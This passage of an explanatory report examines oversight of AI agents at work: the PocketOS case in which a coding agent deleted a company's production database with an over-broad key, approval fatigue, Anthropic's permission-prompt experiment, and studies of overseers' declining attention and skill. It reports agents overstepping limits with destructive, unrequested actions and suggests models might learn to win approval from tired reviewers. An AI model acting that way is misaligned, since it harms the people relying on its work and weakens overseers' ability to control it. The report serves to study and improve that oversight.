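Railway, which keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, later recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that the command had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane credited Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with restoring everything within 30 minutes of finding out, and Cooper confirmed the time to ABC News. But those 30 minutes began long after the deletion. Crane had contacted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of it, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. 6abc dates Crane's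 news of the recovery to the Sunday, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) dates it to Monday 27 April, so PocketOS was without the data for at least two days.

Crane and Railway quote the same deletion command. They agree that the agent found the key on the user's machine, that the key covered the whole account, and that Railway carried out the command immediately. Crane is the only source for the task in staging and the key's original purpose, but is probably reliable on both, since the details also embarrass PocketOS.

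The agent's "confession" is much weaker evidence. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the conversation and whatever record of its steps it can still read. An investigator could check parts of it against the logs, such as whether anybody had asked for a deletion or whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation, but could not confirm from a log of commands that the agent "guessed". It may have, but a model is also likely to write something like that when an angry user asks what it did wrong.

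The confession is still useful for the rule it quotes, which forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks changes to code, so the rule didn't strictly cover deleting a storage volume. The agent wrote, correctly, that deleting the volume was far worse than anything the rule mentioned, but only after deleting it. People who write such rules will always leave something out. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that enforcement has to come from keys and the systems that accept commands.

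Crane complains that every Railway key gives full control. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway, says narrower keys existed, each covering a single workspace or project. He concedes that Railway's set-up page didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. Both have a point, because the narrower keys, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit where a program can act more than what it can do there. Someone managing the live site's domains might still have needed a key to the live project, and that key might still have been able to delete the project's storage.

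Railway had also been warned eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. On 13 April, a user reported having deleted the wrong volume with the same command while trying to fix a database that wouldn't start (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, because the usual 48-hour grace period applied only to deletions through the web dashboard. The user doesn't mention an agent, so the case supports Amazon's general argument that people make such mistakes too. But it also shows that Railway had protected the dashboard, where people usually work, and not the interface that programs use.

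### Comparing the two repairs

| | AWS, December 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An engineer's role with broader permissions than expected | A key for managing domains that covered the whole account |
| Missing check | A second person's approval, according to the *Financial Times* | Any confirmation or delay before the deletion |
| Reversibility | Service restored, reportedly after 13 hours | Data missing for at least two days, then recovered from the host's copies |
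| Repair | Mandatory peer review for production access, and training | A 48-hour delay on deletions by command, and a review of how customers choose keys |

Amazon's main fix is to require peer review before a change, while Railway's is to delay deletions by 48 hours so that people can undo them. Peer review can catch many kinds of mistake, but it takes a colleague's time whenever someone needs access, and it works only if the colleague reads carefully. The delay uses some extra storage but requires no work from anyone until something goes wrong. For deletions it is probably the better safeguard, especially when an agent can issue more commands in an afternoon than a colleague could read in a week.

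The manufacturer could delay every change to a supplier's bank details by 48 hours and send a notice to the supplier's old address. Most honest changes can wait two days, and a supplier who hasn't moved banks would have time to object. The agent must not be able to change the address for notices, or the supplier might never see the warning. A delay can't make every mistake reversible, because nobody can recall a customer list once an agent has emailed it to the wrong person.

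Crane also wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person, and backups stored separately from the original data. Separate backups would have spared PocketOS most of that weekend's trouble, no matter what had deleted the volume.

Railway encourages customers to connect agents through a separate service with short-lived keys and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong. PocketOS's agent got its access from an old key in a file, and an agent connected through the new service can still read such a file if the user's machine allows it. The service helps only once someone has found and cancelled the old keys.

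### Agents nobody registered

Old keys are hard to find even when a company knows which agents it has, and harder when some agents are unregistered. An unregistered agent, which security companies usually call a shadow agent, runs inside an organisation without the knowledge of the people responsible for security or governance.

Most such agents probably begin as a convenience. A clerk at the manufacturer might spend an hour connecting an AI assistant to a work mailbox so that it copies suppliers' queries into a spreadsheet and drafts replies. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) says making one can feel like "assembling a shortcut", and the clerk may not think of it as an agent. Registering it would mean filling in a form, waiting for an answer and perhaps being refused, while using it without registering saves time immediately. The accounts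 department made the same kind of choice about the director's login, on a larger scale.

The security team is unlikely to notice, because the assistant uses the clerk's own login and its activity looks like the clerk's. Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes companies that can see the agents they approved but miss coding agents on individual laptops and automations that employees built for themselves. Token Security sells software for finding such agents, but its account is plausible.

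These agents also outlast their purpose. When a project ends, its members move to other work, and nobody is responsible for switching off the agent. Leaving it on causes the team almost no trouble, while switching it off might break something a colleague depends on. Simko (2026), in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, also from Token Security, warns that an agent that seemed low-risk in January may still have access to a live database in December, long after its creator has left.

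Suppose the manufacturer's staff create four agents a month and each is useful for six months. If nobody retires the old ones, there will be 96 agents after two years, of which only 24 are still useful. The other 72 will still have their credentials, and any of them may have a key with broad access left in a file.

### What the survey of 418 professionals measured

The figure people usually quote for unregistered agents is 82%. It comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), which surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security commissioned and paid for the survey and co-wrote the questionnaire with the Alliance, whose analysts handled the results.

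The survey measured whether respondents had discovered any unknown agents in the previous year, but the press release, Cloud Security Alliance (2026), says that 82% of enterprises "have" them. The Alliance's article describes these as an "AI agent or workflow" that security or IT did not previously know about. Simko describes them as an agent or "autonomous workflow" created without the knowledge of security, IT or governance teams. Both descriptions could include fairly simple automation that stricter definitions would not count as an agent. Simko's is narrower in one way, because it would exclude an agent that the governance team had approved but the security team did not know about.

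The 82% figure also depends on how often companies search for unregistered agents. A company that never searches will find none and be counted in the other 18%, even if it has some. One that searches every month will find plenty, but may have registered them all by the time it answers the survey. The figure could therefore overstate or understate the share of companies that have unknown agents now. It is good evidence that unregistered agents are common, but weaker evidence of how many there are, and it doesn't measure how much they can access.

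The Alliance emphasises the contrast with another result, that 68% of respondents were highly confident in their visibility into agents. If both figures cover everyone surveyed, at least half of the respondents were confident and had also found an unknown agent. Some of them were surely overconfident, particularly among the 41% who had found one more than once. But a security manager who has just found an unregistered agent and closed the gap that hid it has some reason to feel confident.

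| Survey result | Share | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered an unknown agent or workflow in the past year | 82% | How many, and what they could access |
| Made such discoveries several times | 41% | Whether the company had more agents or searched harder |
| Had a formal process for retiring agents | 21% | Whether staff follow it |
| Were highly confident that they fully retire agents | 19% | Whether they are right |
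| Had at least one security incident involving an agent or workflow | 65% | Whether an unregistered agent caused it |

The 21% figure is perhaps the most useful of these, because a respondent can know whether a process exists without searching for anything. Simko adds that 52% had a defined process for creating agents, more than twice the share that had one for retiring them.

The incident figures need more caution. 61% reported that incidents exposed data, 35% reported financial costs, and none reported an incident without material impact. That is hard to believe of any large set of security incidents, and it may mean that respondents counted only the serious ones. Simko also treats the 35% as "one in three enterprises", but it seems to apply only to the 65% that had an incident. If so, about 23% of all respondents reported financial costs.

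The survey also does not show that unregistered agents are more dangerous than approved ones. In the AWS and PocketOS cases, the people responsible for the system knew about the agent and had chosen to use it, but they had missed how much it could access. A complete list of agents would not have prevented either accident unless it also recorded each agent's permissions and somebody had reduced them.

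Expiring credentials would partly solve both problems. If every agent's access lapsed after 90 days unless a named person renewed it, the manufacturer would never have more than about 12 useless agents with working credentials, instead of 72 and rising. Useful agents would sometimes stop because their owner was on holiday, so the firm would need reminders and a deputy for each owner. The rule would not cover the clerk's mailbox assistant while it ran on the clerk's own login. The assistant would stop when the clerk left and IT closed the account, and the accounts department might not learn how many suppliers' queries it had been answering until then.

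## Why people stop checking what agents ask to do

Narrow permissions and expiring credentials limit what an agent can reach. Within those limits, many companies rely on approval prompts, where a person allows or refuses each action before the agent takes it. For example, a coding agent may stop halfway through a task, show the developer a command and wait for approval. A prompt can prevent a disaster only if the person reads and understands it, and people often do neither.

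### What people see and what they check

Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). That is often too little information to judge the request. An agent may ask to run a set-up script, which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the permission prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files (a few cases involved both). In some of these cases, reading the prompt closely would not have helped. People write such reports after something has gone wrong, so the reports can't show how often skipping prompts ends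 badly.

Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes may be much less careful about the actions it asks to take. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Reviewing code can't replace checking actions, because an agent can read a file of passwords or delete a folder without leaving any trace in the code.

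"At least one type" is an easy threshold to meet, since someone might approve only requests to read files without checking them. The sample isn't representative. The researchers recruited through social media and a paid survey site, and kept 203 of 583 submissions. They discarded 251 because they were completed suspiciously fast.

Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents and face more prompts, rather than because knowing about incidents makes people careless. Still, the finding suggests that telling staff about accidents won't achieve much by itself.

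### Two hundred prompts a day

Suppose a developer at the manufacturer uses a coding agent to maintain the payment system. The agent asks for approval 200 times a day. One prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, or about one every 50 working days. If the developer approves a dangerous prompt, it costs the firm $10,000. Reading each prompt properly takes 15 seconds, so reading all of them takes 50 minutes a day.

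Over 50 days, the reading takes about 42 hours, which costs the firm $2,500 at $60 an hour. If reading caught every dangerous command, it would save the firm $10,000, so the firm should want the developer to read. The firm breaks even if reading catches one dangerous command in four.

The developer bears perhaps 5% of the loss, or $500, through blame and a spoiled weekend. Reading the agent's requests saves the developer the equivalent of $12 an hour, but puts the day's other work 50 minutes behind. The clerk who approves payments without reading them has the same incentive problem.

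Incentives are only part of the explanation. Even a developer who intends to read every request will approve thousands without a bad result, until approving becomes a reflex. This decline in attention after many routine prompts is called approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. The cause matters because a reprimand might change a deliberate choice to skip checks, but it won't keep anyone alert after 200 prompts in a day.

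### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) describes a study that measured how often people catch a dangerous permission prompt. Claude Code is the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

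The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated check that can replace prompts blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also published how many commands each caught that the other missed, and the remaining figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
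| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, having a person approve everything in addition to using the check would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, people would have to answer about 1.8 million prompts for each extra command they stopped, which would take nearly 1,000 hours at two seconds a prompt.

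The testers were also least helpful where the check failed. They refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only six (5%) of the 116 it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those. Some commands probably looked harmless to both. The 110 commands that neither stopped are a good reason to keep narrow permissions and delays on deletion, which work even if nobody notices anything wrong.

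Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a point the developer in the example would reach after a quarter of a day. The fall looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue may explain only part of it. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of that prompt at random. Testers who click fastest get through the most prompts, and they may have been careless from the start. Even early in a session, about five testers in six approved a clearly dangerous command.

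The experiment has other limits. The testers worked on unfamiliar code and had nothing to lose, whereas a developer might react faster to a command aimed at their own live database. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. Anyone who refused every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check stopped.

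Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to explain why it was making the check the default on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It therefore had commercial reasons to want the check to catch far more than people did. A gap of 75 percentage points probably wouldn't disappear in a better study, but people's catch rate in an ordinary office could be well above or below 13.6%.

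If it were 13.6%, careful reading would cost even the manufacturer more than it saved. Reading would save an average of $1,360 per dangerous command, or about 14 cents per prompt, which would pay for only eight of the 15 seconds a developer needs to read each one.

### What users do in their own projects

Anthropic's usage data come from real work, but they are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many people click reflexively. The rate might be about the same if everyone read every prompt in full, because most commands are safe. In the example, someone who judged every prompt correctly would refuse only one in 10,000 on safety grounds. The 3% that real users refuse probably includes many harmless commands they didn't want.

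By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People evidently read plans, perhaps because there are fewer of them and a bad one can waste an afternoon. But users probably reject plans mostly for taking the wrong approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

Many users turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, and 62% of users have at some point either turned the checks off or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. If nothing replaces the prompts, this is worse for an employer than careless clicking, because even the testers who had seen 50 prompts caught one in 20 dangerous commands.

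Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database. This fits the experiment but adds little to it, because a model graded the harm and users had chosen how to run the agent and whether to share their data. Those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems.

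Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. This is sensible if reviews are rare and unhurried, but the experiment suggests that a review will achieve little if it is the person's 180th prompt of the day.

### Neglect or a better way of supervising

People who turn off approval prompts may still supervise an agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

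Anthropic thinks that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. There is a good argument for the second approach, because approving every step takes as much attention for listing a folder as for deleting one, while a person who watches the general direction can save their attention for the steps that matter. Anthropic concludes that rules should not require a human to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic would benefit from lighter rules, but its August experiment does support its claim about safety.

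The interruption figures are weaker evidence that experienced users catch harmful actions, because people mostly interrupt to get better work out of the agent. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Other users already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. Users also can't interrupt in time to stop fast damage, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

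Other explanations fit the numbers too. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so new users had to supervise it that way. And people who didn't trust the agent had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found little of the active watching that Anthropic describes. They interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched an agent as it worked, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. Two said correcting an agent midway was inefficient and unreliable, and one of them preferred to stop it and start again. But the interviews were in July and August 2025, when these developers gave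 agents fairly small tasks, so there was less to watch.

Whether automatic approval is neglect depends largely on whether people can undo what the agent does. A developer can test an agent's code and throw it away, so it is often better to let the agent finish and then check the result. Anthropic says software is unusually easy to supervise this way. But a clerk who lets an invoice agent run and checks afterwards may find that it has already sent the money.

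### Shortcuts in place of reading

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed put most of their effort into the time before and after the agent's work. They set limits, agreed a plan and reviewed the result. The review was hard because they hadn't written the code, and some felt they had to start it again each time the agent fixed something. They had developed four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. One developer read the plan and didn't care what the agent did "in between".
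- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, since test results are quicker to read than code.
- They skimmed the agent's output and its summary of its changes, looking for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on unfamiliar ground. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit".

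The researchers defend these shortcuts as necessary when systems produce more than anyone can read. That seems right but incomplete, because an agent can depart from its plan, and if it misunderstood the request, it may write tests that contain the same misunderstanding. Trusting the agent with unfamiliar work is the riskiest shortcut, because that is where people are least able to recognise a mistake. A developer who reads only the plan, the tests and the summary could easily miss a harmful action the agent took along the way.

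One developer did read and approve every line of serious software, because colleagues would rely on them in meetings to know exactly how it worked. The developer who gets 200 prompts a day mostly lacks that kind of personal reason to read the code.

People may also be poor at judging when a shortcut has failed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it. This is a problem for letting an agent run and relying on people to step in when needed, because they have to notice a problem before they can respond to it.

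### The irony of automation

Supervising automation was difficult long before AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge studied the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers often see the operator as unreliable, so they automate everything they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody knew how to automate and gains two new ones, watching the system and taking over when it fails.

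Monitoring an automated system and taking over from it are both harder than they sound. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice, and because operators usually have to do it when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running.

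A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator can't repeat the computer's decisions at the same speed, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

A company may not notice the loss of skill for years. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have. At the manufacturer, a clerk who has matched invoices by hand for ten years knows which suppliers split their deliveries and what their invoices usually look like. A clerk who joined after the agent was introduced has only approved its matches. Both may approve the same payments for years, until the agent fails on an unusual invoice and only the experienced clerk can tell.

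The comparison with coding agents is inexact because Bainbridge's operators lost attention when almost nothing happened, while a developer who answers 200 prompts a day loses it through repetition. An alarm helps an operator who has nothing to look at, but it would only interrupt the developer again.

### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their reasoning has three steps:

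1. Someone who uses an agent has to do their own job while also judging its plans and approving its actions. The agent produces more than they can follow, so they start approving without paying much attention.
2. Because the agent does most of the work, they get less practice and lose the skill to judge it.
3. If developers train models on people's approvals, the models may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Approving without reading then becomes easier still.

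The evidence for the first step is good. The second step is plausible, but many of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite concern people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, not people who supervised an agent. These studies are better evidence that leaving work to AI weakens skills than that overseeing it does. The third step is a possible feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues have not observed. Passi also co-wrote the interview study of the 17 developers, which they cite several times, so their argument and that study are not independent.

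Fatigue is also a different problem from loss of skill. A tired tester would probably do better the next morning, but rest wouldn't help a clerk who has forgotten how to match invoices. Anthropic's experiment lasted one session, which is too short to measure loss of skill.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions while a plan is under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Anthropic's February figures show that people do adapt, but partly by turning the prompts off.

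Another objection is that better tools, with clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. But explanations can be wrong, people may trust an action more just because it comes with one, and no display can stop people getting tired during a long session. These are fair points against relying on tools that help people check, but they are weaker against tools that do the checking themselves. In Anthropic's experiment, such a tool caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did.

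Some people also expect oversight to become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated. Training on people's ratings may not produce such systems, because people tend to prefer fluent and confident answers even when these make them less sceptical. The manufacturer has to decide who checks this month's payments before the question is settled.

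*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* can help a firm think about where loss of skill might matter. It contains 8,356 risk scenarios, which a language model wrote from descriptions of 2,078 job tasks. In 21.3% of the scenarios, people lose skills or the ability to oversee. Most of these describe workers who stop questioning the agent's output or judging it for themselves.

That share is weak evidence of how common the problem is at work, because a model trained on many warnings about fading skills will readily generate more of them. The scenarios are still useful as a checklist, for example to find jobs in which someone approves an agent's advice but no longer does the task.

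### Plans, fewer prompts, rotation and friction

One remedy is to have people approve a plan for the whole task instead of each step. Anthropic's figures suggest that people do read plans, and a plan is easier to understand than a line of code. But the agent can depart from the plan, and a plan rarely lists every action. At PocketOS, a plan to fix a login problem might not have mentioned deleting a storage volume. Approving plans is a good way to catch misunderstandings, but the agent also needs firm limits on what it can do while carrying them out.

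Asking less often is probably the most promising change. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its general programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share held for the developer's 200 prompts, one or two a day would involve an irreversible action. The next table assumes that the firm keeps two prompts a day, that they include all the dangerous ones, and that the developer spends two minutes on each.

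| | 200 prompts a day | 2 prompts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for each dangerous one | 10,000 | 100 |
| Reading time for each dangerous one | 42 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Cost of that time to the firm | $2,500 | $200 |
| What reading earns the developer in trouble avoided | $12 an hour | $150 an hour |

A developer who faces 200 prompts is better off not reading them, but with only two, reading is worthwhile for the developer as well as the firm, without any bonus or threat. Having so few prompts also makes it realistic to explain each request properly. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that a prompt should show whether people could recover from the action.

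The hard part is choosing which prompts to drop. If the sorting lets one dangerous command in ten through unseen, the firm still loses an average of $1,000 for each dangerous command, however carefully the developer reads the rest. Letting users tick "always allow" is a poor way to sort, because it removes prompts by type and people tick it when they are tired of answering. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, reports that when an automated review decides what to ask, users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. This shows that companies can cut prompts a great deal, but the figure doesn't measure whether they keep the right ones.

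Rotation and enforced breaks could limit fatigue, but by Anthropic's figures the benefit would be small. Even if a fresh person took over every 50 prompts and always caught 17% of dangerous commands, 83% would still get through. Handovers also take time. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Rotation looks more useful for maintaining skills, if people alternate between supervising an agent and doing the same work without one.

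Deliberate friction means making approval slower so that people have to think. Mitchell and colleagues suggest, for example, that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, or say what assumption their approval rests on. If this takes 30 seconds per prompt, it would add 100 minutes to a day with 200 prompts, and many developers would turn the prompts off. With two prompts, it would add one minute. Friction therefore makes most sense after a firm has cut the number of prompts. It works badly alongside output targets, which reward people for getting through approvals quickly.

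A firm can find out whether people are reading the agent's requests by planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues also suggest. If the manufacturer gave each of 25 developers one harmless fake request a week, it would have about 1,250 results a year, enough to see whether attention was falling. Developers would also get feedback every week instead of every ten weeks. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it, so the firm should tell staff that the fakes exist and aren't the agent's mistakes. It should also keep the results out of performance reviews. Otherwise developers may refuse anything slightly unusual to protect their scores, and the agent will get less done.

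None of this preserves a skill that nobody practises. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The manufacturer could have each clerk match 20 invoices a week without seeing the agent's answers, then compare the clerk's answers with the agent's. This might take an hour, and it would also measure the clerks' error rate.

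## Who is held responsible when an agent fails

A clerk who can still match invoices by hand will catch the agent's mistakes only if they think checking is part of the job. The firm influences that belief long before anything goes wrong, partly through how it describes the agent. Some companies give agents a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. In 2024 the software company Lattice announced AI "employees" that it would train and manage like people, then dropped part of the idea after complaints (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*).

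### Calling an agent an employee

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. They found that 31% said their leaders described AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. They illustrate the practice with an imaginary accounts payable agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job description and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices and recommends payments, but a human manager must approve each payment. Apart from the name and the reviews, it is much like the manufacturer's invoice agent.

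About a week after the survey, the researchers ran an experiment with the same managers. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and the others reviewed job descriptions. The researchers randomly varied only who had supposedly drafted the documents. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, or from Alex, a human employee who reported to them. The analysis covers 813 managers, 713 of whom submitted reviewed documents.

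Across the whole sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any primary outcome. Managers caught about 41% of the errors whether they thought an AI tool or an AI employee had written the drafts.

The label did seem to matter to managers whose companies already listed agents on their charts:

| Managers at companies with agents on the chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
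| Planted errors caught | 37% | 30% | −7 points |
| Accuracy score (F1) | 0.44 | 0.37 | −7 points, or 16% |
| Asked for a further review | 50% | 72% | +22 points, or 44% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% | +8 points |

The accuracy score combines recall, the share of errors a manager caught, with precision, the share of the manager's flags that were real errors:

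F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If there are 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages, seven of them correctly, the manager has a precision of 70%, a recall of 35% and an F1 score of 0.47. Flagging passages that aren't wrong also lowers the score.

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that the extra requests for review amount to "passing the buck", which is only partly fair to the managers. Managers who requested a review were rewarded if they had caught fewer than half the errors and penalised if they had caught half or more. Most managers at these companies probably caught fewer than half, so asking for help was usually the right choice. The "AI employee" label also made their requests match their own performance better, by about 17 points.

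A second review may make up for a weaker first one. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the errors that remain, and managers are as likely to ask for a second review when they did the first one well as when they did it badly. With the tool label, the first manager catches 37% of errors and half the batches get a second review, so the two together catch 49%. With the employee label, the first manager catches only 30%, but 72% of batches get a second review, and the total is again 49%. The employee label therefore requires 22 more reviews per 100 batches for the same accuracy, or about seven hours of managers' time at 20 minutes each. If the second reviewer also thinks of the drafter as a colleague and catches only 30%, the total falls to 45%.

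### How far to trust the subgroup

The result for these companies matters because they already treat agents as staff. For everyone else, "AI employee" was an unfamiliar phrase in an experiment, and they may well have ignored it. If more companies put agents on their organisation charts, the subgroup's result may be a better guide to the future than the average.

But the subgroup is small, with only about 60 managers for each label if 23% of the 813 worked at such companies. If the label's true effect were the same at both kinds of company, chance would produce a gap this large in about 1 in 30 experiments for accuracy, 1 in 250 for requests for review, and 1 in 16 for the responsibility that managers assigned to themselves. The responsibility result is therefore the least certain, although it best explains the others.

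Bedard (2026) registered the experiment in *AI Framing and Review Behavior* before it began. The public part of the registration doesn't mention organisation charts, and the detailed analysis plan isn't public, so it is unclear whether Bedard planned this comparison in advance. This matters because researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find a group with a striking result.

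The companies also chose whether to list agents. Those that did tended to be larger, and their participating managers were more often middle managers than executives. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, the technology industry and daily AI use did not explain the pattern, but they don't report checking seniority. The human label produced no similar drop in accuracy, so chance is a less likely explanation, but someone should repeat the experiment with a few hundred managers from companies that list agents.

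Many accounts of the study leave out these limits. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* and *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) summarise the researchers' articles in *Harvard Business Review* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Both report that managers caught 18% fewer errors in a study of more than 1,200 managers, but neither mentions the subgroup, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the figure applies to managers in general. Neither explains the 18%. It is probably the fall in the share of errors caught, which is about 19% in the March draft, so it may come from another version of the analysis. The 16% in the paper's abstract is the fall in F1.

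Rogelberg also leaves out the subgroup, and reports that the AI employee group worried 7% more about being replaced. In the March draft, the label had no detectable effect on job insecurity. Managers whose leaders called AI a teammate did worry more, but that is a correlation in the survey. The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) describes the results correctly, as does Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*

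Three of the four researchers work for the research institute of BCG, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI. BCG might gain from a finding that companies need help redesigning their work, though companies could follow the paper's advice cheaply without hiring a consultant.

### Formal and real authority

Wiles and colleagues use a distinction from Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) to explain why a label might change how people check. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over what happens, which usually belongs to whoever has the information. A manager who knows little about a proposal often does best to accept the recommendation of a subordinate who has studied it. The subordinate then has real authority, although the manager keeps formal authority.

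The clerk who approves the invoice agent's payments has formal authority over all of them, but real authority only over those the clerk has read closely enough to know whether to refuse. Managers in the experiment had the right to correct every error. At companies with agents on the organisation chart, they left 63% of the errors uncorrected when they thought a tool had written the draft, and 70% when they thought an AI employee had.

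In Aghion and Tirole's model, leaving decisions to subordinates gives them more reason to work hard on their proposals, because the boss rarely overrules them. This incentive doesn't apply to software, so a firm that stops checking an agent saves the reviewer's time but gets no extra effort from the agent.

Wiles and colleagues add that people shift some of the blame to the agent. People tend to check work carefully when they expect to answer for it. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles says that someone who finds an error in their own spreadsheet thinks "I made a mistake", but someone who calls the spreadsheet Steve may come to think that Steve made the mistake. Krass reports that one company named its agent Kevin, and that when something goes wrong its staff ask why Kevin made a mistake. An employee who made a mistake might lose a bonus or go on a training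 course, but an agent can't, so any blame people assign to it doesn't make anyone more careful.

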